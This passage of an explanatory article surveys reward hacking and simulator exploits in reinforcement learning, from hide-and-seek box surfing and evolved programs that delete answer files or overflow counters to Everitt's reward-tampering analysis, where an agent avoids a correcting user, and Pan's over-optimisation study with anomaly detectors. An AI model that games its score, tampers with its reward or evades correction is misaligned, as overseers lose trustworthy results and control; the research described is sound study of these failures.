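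Lee and colleagues give the weights of their reward. A metre of progress earns 1 point and a metre gained on a nearby car earns 3. Touching a car subtracts 6 points, plus half the squared difference in speed. A light touch at equal speed therefore cancels the points from gaining 2 metres on a rival, and the agent comes out ahead if the touch gains it more than that. This differs from a steward's view that a driver must not push.

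The agent started last of 20 cars in four-lap races against the game's own drivers, and consistently won on all three tracks. Lee and colleagues compared its winning margins with those of Mikail Hizal, a former world champion, in the same task. The agent's margins were larger than Hizal's at Tokyo and Spa, and larger than most of his at Sarthe. The agent did not race Hizal directly, so "champion-level" here means beating the same computer drivers by as much as a champion does.

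At Sarthe, the camera-based agent also spent more time in contact with other cars than Hizal did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to chance in the crowded first corner. A version of GT Sophy with exact positions touched other cars less on that track, which suggests that the camera's limits also contributed. The method for choosing the final policy allowed the difference because it only required less contact than in Hizal's worst race. Lee and colleagues used a written rule instead of a committee, and it selected the version with the largest winning margin among those that met this limit.

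## Hide-and-seek: exploiting errors in the simulator

The failures with the boat, the bicycle and the racing cars came from what their designers rewarded. An agent can also score well by exploiting mistakes in the simulator, and a better reward may not prevent this. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example, a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI's agents played nearly 500 million times. The researchers wanted to see whether competition would lead agents to use objects as tools without being rewarded for it.

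One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with walls, boxes and ramps. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body. It can grab and move an object in front of it, or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score, and neither team earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

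The reward also includes a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Without it, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly, according to OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, as reported by Packt Hub. A hider that gets far enough away is out of sight, so it receives the reward for hiding.

### Six strategies

The agents learned by self-play, on the same training system as OpenAI Five. Their strategies appeared in this order.

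| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter out of boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter |
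| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The figure of 458 million comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Each new strategy made the other team's old one fail, which gave that team something new to learn. When the researchers replaced the competition with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, the agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose. But OpenAI found that agents that had learned through competition to place boxes precisely for a shelter could not apply this skill to other tasks with only a little extra training.

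The researchers had expected hiding, chasing and forts, and the first four strategies did not surprise them. After 110 million games, they suspected that the agents had nothing more to learn. The agents began riding on boxes, which the researchers call box surfing, after another 270 million games, so an inspection at 110 million games would have found no sign of it.

Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself even when its feet are not on the floor. An agent on top of a box can therefore grab the box and slide across the arena with it. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because any pull on the crate pushes back on the person.

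Two other tricks relied on faults in how the simulator computed contact between objects. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles, as Inverse reports. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI post reproduced by Tech Monitor.

The reward was correct in all of these cases. A seeker that surfs up to a shelter and looks over the wall has found the hiders, but the simulator should not have allowed it to surf.

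### Exploits from evolutionary search

Some of the clearest simulator exploits come from evolutionary search, which differs from the reinforcement learning described so far. It makes many variants of a program, scores each one as a whole, and builds the next generation from the best, without working out which actions in an attempt contributed to the score.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s to train neural networks on eight Atari games. The algorithm starts with one network of 1.7 million weights and makes 798 copies, adding different random noise to each. Every copy plays one game. The algorithm then averages the weights of the 50 highest scorers to get the next network, with the best copy counting for about 8% of the average and the fiftieth for 0.02%.

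One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. A network completed the first level and then kept hopping, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Instead, the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000 for a program. The trick was unreliable, since the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games. The other two training runs averaged about 17,000 and 5,000 points.

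*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this case and many others from researchers who work with evolutionary search. It includes only the most striking of 90 submissions, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. In one case, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a program to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the program decides how hard to press on the drums. A good score required low forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot.

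Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, can't store a number above 65,535, so a force of 65,536 units becomes 0. The simulator sometimes recorded no force for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft, and the program got a perfect score.

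The lesson applies to reinforcement learning because it too optimises only the score, so points from a bug count as much as points from skill. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also show that a more specialised evolution strategy estimates its updates in the same way as the simplest policy-gradient method, except that it randomly varies the network's weights instead of its actions. Their own version differs more. It ranks whole games without discounting and does not clip the rewards, so it may favour different exploits from those a typical Atari agent would find. But the hide-and-seek agents, which were trained with a policy-gradient method, also exploited their simulator.

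### Three places for the fault

Lehman and colleagues describe two similar-looking problems that Karl Sims ran into in 1994 when he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. In the first, Sims scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, they grew tall and stiff and fell over, some adding a somersault to get further. The fault was in the score rather than the physics, since tall things do move fast when they fall. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

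In water, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot forward at impossible speeds. Here the fault was in the physics. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances the world in short time steps and treats speed and force as constant within each one. The simplest example is a weight bouncing on a spring. If x is its position, v its speed, h the length of a time step and ω (omega) a measure of how fast it bounces, one step gives

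new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². When we substitute the new values, the xv terms cancel, and the new energy is (1 + h²ω²) times the old. A real spring would gain no energy. The error adds only 0.01% per step for a slow bounce with hω = 0.01, but 25% for a fast twitch with hω = 0.5. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they gained energy from the same kind of error. Letting them settle first would not have stopped this, so Sims had to patch the simulator.

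The fault can also lie in the code, files or sensor readings that produce the agent's score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term reward tampering for cases where an agent improperly influences this process. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolutionary search, came close to this. Its score compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. A more exact comparison would not have helped, because the correct answers were gone.

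| Where the fault lies | Example | What the repair has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Tall creatures that fall over | What the score measures |
| Simulated physics | Swimmers that gain energy by twitching | How the simulator computes motion |
| Record of the reward | A program that deletes the answer files | What the agent can reach, or what it gains by changing the record |

Designers sometimes respond to a physics fault by changing the reward instead of fixing the physics. In one variant of hide-and-seek, agents also lost points for taking objects outside the play area. This discourages agents from pushing a ramp through the wall, but the simulator still allows it. Repairing the physics can be slow. When William Punch used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the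 energy model patched it, but the search quickly broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

### Keeping an agent from changing its reward

Most simulators prevent tampering by keeping the reward code outside the simulated world, but bugs can break this separation. Some versions of Super Mario let a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers, so they look for designs in which it would gain nothing by tampering.

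They illustrate this with a small board on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, so a diamond should earn +1 and a rock −1, but the reward code starts with these values swapped. A user on the board corrects them if the agent walks past, and the agent can also switch either value between +1 and −1 by stepping on a special tile. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the correct reward is 0. An ordinary agent that plans well sets both values to +1 and collects 2.

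The proposed fix is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. Stepping on a tile to switch the rewards then brings no benefit, because the agent still values the results by the current function. However, an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the current one, even if it is faulty. On this board, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current function would guide all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

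Agents can also falsify the input to the reward code without changing the code itself, for example by taping pictures of diamonds over a camera lens. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world, which it needs to keep accurate in order to plan. Their arguments are theoretical and depend on assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The remedies also don't correct a badly written reward.

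### Bug or invention?

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place this move on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego brick and write that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. In both cases, training produced a high-scoring solution that the designers had not thought of. People admire the move but call the flip a failure because AlphaGo's designers wanted to win and nobody wanted an upside-down brick.

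Lehman and colleagues' own classification depends on intention in this way. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how it would push a small box without grasping it. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open and left them holding it. Lehman and colleagues class this as an exploited bug because it defeated the purpose of the experiment, but an engineer who wanted a damaged robot to keep working would welcome it. In another experiment, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which they count as a valid solution. Its designers had asked for a gait in which no foot touches the ground, and had assumed that there wasn't one.

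Box surfing falls between the two. Baker and colleagues list it as one of their six strategies and also discuss it among unwanted behaviours. It was a welcome result for a study of how far tool use would go, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting, but it would be useless to someone training a warehouse robot. A second Q\*bert trick, in which the agent jumps off the pyramid to lure an enemy to its death, is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points for a new one, which sounds like a clever tactic within the rules. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, call it a known bug in which the game fails to count the lost life.

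Tampering raises the same difficulty. Everitt and colleagues point out that the mathematical description of a task is not enough to determine whether an agent is tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it are allowed.

Running a policy on a real machine exposes many simulator errors, whatever the designers intended. Feldt's braking program, for example, would wreck a real aircraft. But this test doesn't apply to Q\*bert, where the game program is the whole environment and its bugs are part of it. A behaviour can also pass the test and still be unwanted. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-management system that discovers a security flaw in the real routing software. Exploiting the flaw would work outside a simulator, but the designers would still not want it.

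## Racing drones and table tennis: from the simulator to real opponents

A policy trained in a simulator often does worse on a real machine. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. Despite this gap, two drones and a table-tennis robot trained in simulators have beaten champions or ranked professionals since 2022. Their developers used fairly ordinary rewards and put much of their work into making the simulators trustworthy.

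### Swift and fifty seconds of real flight

Drone-racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a course of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on a track with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. One part of Swift estimates the drone's position from a camera and motion sensors. The policy, a small neural network, turns this estimate into the same thrust and turning commands that human pilots send. Its reward at each step is

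reward = a(d − d′) + b × exp(−kδ⁴) − roughness − crash

Here a, b and k are positive constants. The first term rewards progress and penalises retreat, as in Gran Turismo; d is the distance to the centre of the next gate before the step, and d′ is the distance after it. In the second term, δ is the angle between the camera's direction and the next gate. The fourth power keeps this term almost constant while the gate is near the middle of the picture, but makes it fall steeply as the gate moves further away from the middle. Roughness increases with fast turning and sudden changes of command. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt.

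Nobody wins a race by looking at gates. The designers rewarded it because Swift estimates its position more accurately when it can see one.

Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying at once. But the simulator's aerodynamic forces were slightly inaccurate, and a real drone's position estimate drifts at high speed, partly because the camera image blurs. The researchers therefore flew the trained policy on the real track for three runs totalling about 50 seconds, while an external system recorded the drone's exact position.

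They used these recordings to correct the simulator. For the physics, the program found the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and averaged the simulator's errors at those moments. To take an invented example, if the simulator predicts an acceleration of 20 m/s² and the real drone averaged 1.5 m/s² less than predicted in similar moments, the corrected figure is 18.5 m/s². The errors in the position estimate were more random, so a statistical model generated many plausible patterns of drift for the agent to practise with. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of flying and correcting changed its lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

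Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total. An evenly matched racer would win at least that many about one time in five. The lap times are better evidence of Swift's advantage. Over hundreds of laps, it was faster on average and more consistent than any of the pilots, and its best race was half a second quicker than the best human one. It also reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for the pilots, although their cameras sent four times as many pictures a second.

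### Training on many versions of the simulator

With domain randomisation, designers address the reality gap by training the agent in many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different physics, rather than correcting a single version. At the start of every attempt, the program draws new values for properties such as drag, motor strength and response time. The agent usually can't observe these values directly, so it needs a policy that works for most of them.

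Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone can take a corner in two ways. A wide turn always earns 6 points. A tight turn earns 10 if the drag is close to the simulator's standard value, but otherwise the drone crashes and loses 10. An agent that trains only with the standard value learns the tight turn. If the drag varies and the tight turn works in 30% of the versions, the tight turn's average score falls to 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and the agent learns the wide turn instead. The tight turn is better only if it works in more than 80% of the versions.

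An exploit that depends on one exact error therefore no longer raises the agent's average score. But the agent becomes more cautious, and it gives up 4 points at every such corner if the standard drag happens to be correct. Randomisation also can't remove an error that all the versions share. In hide-and-seek, for example, varying the weight of the boxes would not have stopped the agents from surfing on them.

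Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomise the simulator's physics when they trained Swift, and they report poor results for a policy trained with randomised physics. In simulated tests with more realistic air forces or position errors, that policy could not complete a lap, while Swift could. They tested only one way of randomising, on one track. A team from Delft University of Technology has since used randomisation to win a real competition.

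### MonoRace

The competition took place in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. TU Delft points out that the organisers supplied the drones and designed the track, whereas Swift had raced in its own researchers' laboratory. The organisers allowed one camera per drone and no external tracking, which also ruled out Swift's way of collecting data. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. The paper appeared in Science Robotics on 14 October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

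The policy has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Its reward has eight terms, several of which resemble Swift's.

| What the reward depends on | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Getting closer to the next gate | reward | reward, with a cap for slower policies |
| Passing a gate | – | bonus |
| Missing the centre of a gate | – | penalty |
| Where the camera points | reward for facing the next gate | penalty if the gate is over 60° off-centre |
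| Turning fast | penalty | penalty |
| Abrupt commands | penalty for any change | penalty for large changes |
| Low motor commands | – | penalty, in one version |
| Crashing | −5 | −10 |

The cap limits how many metres of progress count per second. With a cap of 10 metres a second, a drone flying at 20 earns points no faster than one flying at 10, and is more likely to crash. The fastest version, M16, started from an earlier policy that could already fly the course, and its further training rewarded passing gates but not the progress between them. An agent that already reaches the gates no longer needs the partial reward, much as the Lego-stacking arm could learn from success alone when its attempts started partway through the task.

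Bahnam and colleagues measured 30 properties of the drone from high-speed flights, then varied them in training. Most versions trained with values up to 40 or 50% either side of the measurements, and for M16 the limit was between 15 and 50%. On M16's fastest lap, the real forces and motor speeds at times differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable. This success came from randomising around good measurements, so it doesn't show that randomisation can replace them.

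Real completion times closely matched the simulated average. Crash rates were harder to predict, because the simulator left out errors in the vision system. The version that won the time trial for autonomous drones crashed on two of its seven flights, both times because the acceleration exceeded what its accelerometer could measure.

Some terms in the reward make up for things missing from the simulator. The simulator supplies the drone's position wherever the camera points, so without the camera penalty the drone would lose nothing by looking away from the gates. The team added the motor penalty after an early policy overheated the real drone's motors by repeatedly switching them between minimum and maximum. The simulator doesn't model temperature, so varying its parameters would not have discouraged this switching.

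MonoRace beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent has a recorded finishing time. Two human pilots in another race took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. The results give no time for either competitor in the final, so that win is weaker evidence of MonoRace's speed. The drone's top speed on the track was 28.23 metres a second, or just over 100 km/h.

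### Ace at the table

Sony AI (2026) announced Ace, a table-tennis robot with eight joints, in April 2026 alongside a paper in Nature. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Ace learned its rally strokes entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, and the real robot used them without further training. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* that an optimisation program instead searched for the serves in simulation, and the robot then played them back as fixed movements.

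The simulator has to be very accurate for this to work. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, calculated that an error of about a sixth of a degree in the racket's angle can move the ball's landing point by 10 centimetres. They measured how each joint responds to commands and built the results into the training simulator. Other models simulate the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket by combining physical formulas with corrections learned from data.

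Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes a reward term that the team added before facing professionals, who left the robot less time to react. The term rewards the robot for how freely it can move its arm when it hits the ball. The reward increases with the time between the bounce and the hit, and decreases with how far the robot's base moves during that time. The robot earns the most by reading the ball's flight early and getting into position before the bounce.

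The team also applied domain randomisation to its search for serves, which are fixed movements, by varying the simulated ball toss instead of using a single one. Far fewer serves then failed on the real robot, though Sony AI gives no figures.

In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, as Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players* reports. A year later, it was beating most of the professionals it played.

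| Opponent, February to April 2026 | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | no | 100% |
| Shiomi, first session | 32 (women) | no | 75% |
| Shiomi, second session | 32 (women) | no | 100% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | no | 0% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | no | 100% |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | yes | 33% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | yes | 50% |
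| Hirano | 5 (women) | yes | 100% |

Ace therefore won at least one match against seven of eight professionals. Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine, probably because they treat Shiomi's two sessions as two players. Each session had only a few matches, and none of the opponents had played Ace before their first session, so they had little time to look for weaknesses like the one amateurs learned to exploit in KataGo. Miu Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a stronger serve or more power could break through its defence.

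### Footballers rewarded only for goals

Ace and both drones learned from rewards with several parts. In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI described a humanoid robot that learned football by self-play, with scoring as its only objective. Its *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports that this training lasted 140 simulated years. The robot learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, although none of these skills was rewarded separately.

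This applies only to the self-play stage. Before that, the policy practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human movement to follow, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026). The policy also built on a model trained on human data. This preparation probably made the sparse reward usable, because a humanoid that can't yet walk would almost never score a goal.

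Skild AI has shown the robot playing on a real pitch, but it has not published match statistics or explained how it transferred the policy from the simulator. The evidence, all of it from the company, shows that the transfer is possible but not how reliable the robot is or how well it plays.

### What a real machine does not reveal

Real-world tests reveal errors in a simulator's physics only in the conditions they cover. Ace's simulator overestimated air drag on very fast shots, so shots that landed on the simulated table flew past the end of the real one. The team discovered this only when stronger opponents made the robot hit harder.

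A badly chosen reward can pass any such test. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward would have favoured circling on a real bicycle too, and better physics or more domain randomisation would only have made the circling more reliable.

Swift has a mild version of this problem. Its reward measures progress through the gates and does not account for the other drone, though the aim in a race is to finish first. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift flies for the fastest expected time whatever the state of the race, so it may risk too much when ahead and too little when behind. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead. Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the opponent, and only two from being slower. MonoRace, whose reward also did not account for other drones, flew into one during a four-drone race and finished third.

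Races and matches measure winning separately from the training reward, but they don't measure everything a designer might want. Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to step back. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Sony AI that this habit "just emerged" in training and that the team doesn't particularly like it, since it may limit the robot's variety of shots. Early hitting works on a real table and Ace wins matches with it, so the habit doesn't show up as a fault in either the physics or the score.

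## Traffic, epidemics and insulin: measuring over-optimisation

Most of the failures so far were found because somebody happened to watch the agent. Such cases can't show how often a faulty score does harm, or whether a stronger agent makes the harm worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried to measure this, which they said nobody had yet studied systematically. They trained agents of different strengths on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulators, and judged each agent by a true reward that it never received. Leike and colleagues had also used hidden measures this way, but on boards with only a few cells.

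In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The agent sees the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. On one road, cars merge from a ramp onto a highway, and on another, four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas, to model COVID-19 in a population. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections. It can then raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, which has five stages. In the insulin simulator, the agent treats a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and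 shoots at enemies.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three types, which they explain with traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to reduce carbon emissions, gentle acceleration. One type of faulty reward counts both goals but weights them wrongly, for example by giving acceleration too little weight. The reward for Knox's self-driving car had this fault, so the car scored more by crashing than by staying parked.

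A reward can also measure the wrong concept, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological error. Congestion could mean long commutes or low average speeds, and an agent can improve one while making the other worse. Finally, a reward can have the wrong scope. If the city measures speeds only on its highways, because monitoring every road would cost too much, the agent can push the congestion onto local streets.

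The highway merge shows what happens when average speed replaces commute time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 human drivers are on the highway and one self-driving car is on the ramp, each with 1,000 metres to go. If the car merges, everyone has to slow down a little. If it stops on the ramp, the others can drive faster, but it takes 300 seconds to arrive.

| | The car merges | The car stops on the ramp |
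|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 19 highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed (proxy reward)** | **20 m/s** | **23.75 m/s** |
| Commute of the 19 highway cars | 50 s | 40 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 50 s | 300 s |
| **Average commute (true reward)** | **50 s** | **53 s** |

A car's speed can't fall below zero, so stopping this one lowers the average speed by only 1 m/s, however long it waits, but its commute time can grow without limit. If it waits ten minutes, the average commute rises to 68 seconds, while the average speed during the wait stays at 23.75 m/s. With these numbers, blocking the ramp would still earn the higher proxy reward even if three of the twenty cars were stuck there.

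In the simulator, agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer.

### Nine proxy rewards

For each proxy reward, Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. They then checked whether the true reward was lower in larger networks.

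| Simulator | Fault in the proxy reward | Type | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | weights | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commute time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | weights | no | no |
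| Epidemic | ignores political cost | concept | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | weights | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | concept | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk instead of treatment cost | concept | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights and in three of the four with wrong concepts, but the researchers picked the cases themselves, and nine are too few to support a general rule.

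In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, while the proxy reward rose quickly. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The agents' behaviour also changed at these points, as when the larger networks stopped merging. Someone who tested only the small networks would have seen reasonable driving and had little reason to expect a blocked ramp. Box surfing in hide-and-seek was a similar surprise, appearing long after the researchers thought the agents had nothing more to learn.

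The drop may look abrupt partly because of which network sizes the researchers tried. Those sizes span a wide range, so the change between two neighbouring networks could look more gradual if someone trained the sizes in between. It also isn't obvious why an agent needs a larger network to do something as simple as stop a car. Network size may matter here mainly because it affects how reliably training finds the policy with the highest score.

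### Early restrictions and expensive insulin

In the epidemic case, the proxy reward counts infections and the severity of restrictions, as stand-ins for public health and the economy. The true reward also includes political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive-care use had risen. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which earns a high proxy reward. Pan and colleagues count this behaviour as a failure because strict rules without clear signs of infection could cause public unrest. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger network's policy.

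The insulin case is even more debatable. The proxy reward is a medical measure of the risk that the patient's blood sugar will fall dangerously low. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, because a patient with little money might choose the cheapest plan over the safest. Pan and colleagues used average prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit after an episode of low blood sugar, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin.

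Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. If a larger network gave 10 extra units a day, for example, the extra insulin would cost $1,168 a year and would pay for itself only if it prevented almost one emergency visit a year. A patient who rarely needs emergency care would therefore be at lower risk but pay more.

### When a faulty reward did no harm

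In the other four cases, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". The true reward was the ordinary game score, which should be hard to raise without shooting. Larger networks shot less but still scored more, because they flew better and survived longer, and the game also gives points for passing checkpoints.

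Some of these agents avoided shooting in another way, by exploiting a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level while the game keeps running. The plane never moved, so it stayed alive and collected a high proxy reward. This is reward hacking, but the table lists this case as harmless because the table records only how the true reward changed with network size.

### Longer training, finer control and better information

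A larger network is only one way to make an agent more capable, so Pan and colleagues varied three other things, each in one simulator.

When Riverraid agents trained for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first. Further training then lowered the true reward. This is a clear case of over-optimisation, and it occurred with a type of fault that had seemed harmless when only the network size varied.

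The experiment in the traffic simulator varied how precisely the agent could control its cars by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, for example, an acceleration of 1.3 becomes 1.5. Smaller steps gave the agent finer control but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population for infection gave the agent better information. The true reward again tended to fall, though only slightly.

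The last two results are less consistent with the idea that stronger agents exploit a faulty score more effectively. In both, the agents did worse on the true reward, but the proxy reward they were trained to maximise stayed about the same.

### A good correlation is not enough

Pan and colleagues tested whether such failures happen only when the proxy is only weakly related to the true reward. They took two saved versions of each policy, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two rewards. A correlation of 1 means that the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

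In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even where the agent learned to exploit the proxy. It was lower for the trained version than for the early one, but still high. The exception was the highway merge with average speed as the reward, where the correlation was negative.

A proxy can correlate well with the true goal and still train an agent to do the wrong thing, as the invented numbers for the merge illustrate. Suppose that early in training the agent always merges, and traffic moves at 18, 20 or 22 m/s in different attempts. The average commutes are then 55.6, 50 and 45.5 seconds, so the correlation between speed and short commutes is almost 1. Now add one attempt in which the car stops on the ramp, with an average speed of 23.75 m/s and an average commute of 53 seconds. The correlation across all four attempts drops to about 0.4, which is still positive. But the new attempt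 has the highest speed, so training will make stopping on the ramp more common.

A correlation describes a whole set of attempts, while training selects for the highest scores. The correlation also depends on whose behaviour is measured. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the same two rewards on the merge for a policy that imitates human drivers, and found a clear positive correlation. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their driving can't show how the reward scores a car that does. Laidlaw and colleagues later based a formal definition of reward hacking on this observation.

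### Looking for policies that behave oddly

In a real city, nobody may be able to measure the true reward until the damage is done. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed Polynomaly, a test in which a detector must flag problematic policies without access to the true reward. The detector can compare each policy with a reference policy that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The researchers chose small or medium-sized networks as references because these had usually behaved well.

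Their own detectors compare actions. At each step, a detector takes the probabilities that the two policies give to the possible actions and calculates how far apart they are. One of the distances they used, the Hellinger distance, is

H = √(1 − Σ√(p(a) × q(a)))

where p(a) and q(a) are the two policies' probabilities for action a. Suppose that the reference policy in the epidemic simulator lowers restrictions with probability 0.1, keeps them with 0.8 and raises them with 0.1, while a new policy has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The square roots add up to 0.1 + 0.566 + 0.224 = 0.889, which gives a distance of 0.33. Identical policies have a distance of 0, and policies with no actions in common have a distance of 1. The detector then combines the steps into one number, by taking either the average distance or the range between the smallest and the largest.

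The table shows how often a randomly chosen problematic policy got a higher number than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Simulator and fault | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81% | 76% |
| Highway merge, wrong scope | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 55% | 71% |
| Narrowing lanes, wrong weights | 89% | 74% |
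| Epidemic, wrong concept | 60% | 88% |

Each of the first two detectors did well on some tasks and hardly better than guessing on others. A third, which averaged a different distance, scored 45% on the epidemic task. To choose the right detector, a designer would have to know what was wrong with the reward, and could then correct the reward instead. The test was also easier than real use, because one of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

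Comparing actions can also miss small differences whose effects add up. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate this in the insulin simulator with a policy that is only a little more likely than the reference policy to give slightly less insulin. The difference in any single dose is small, but the effects accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

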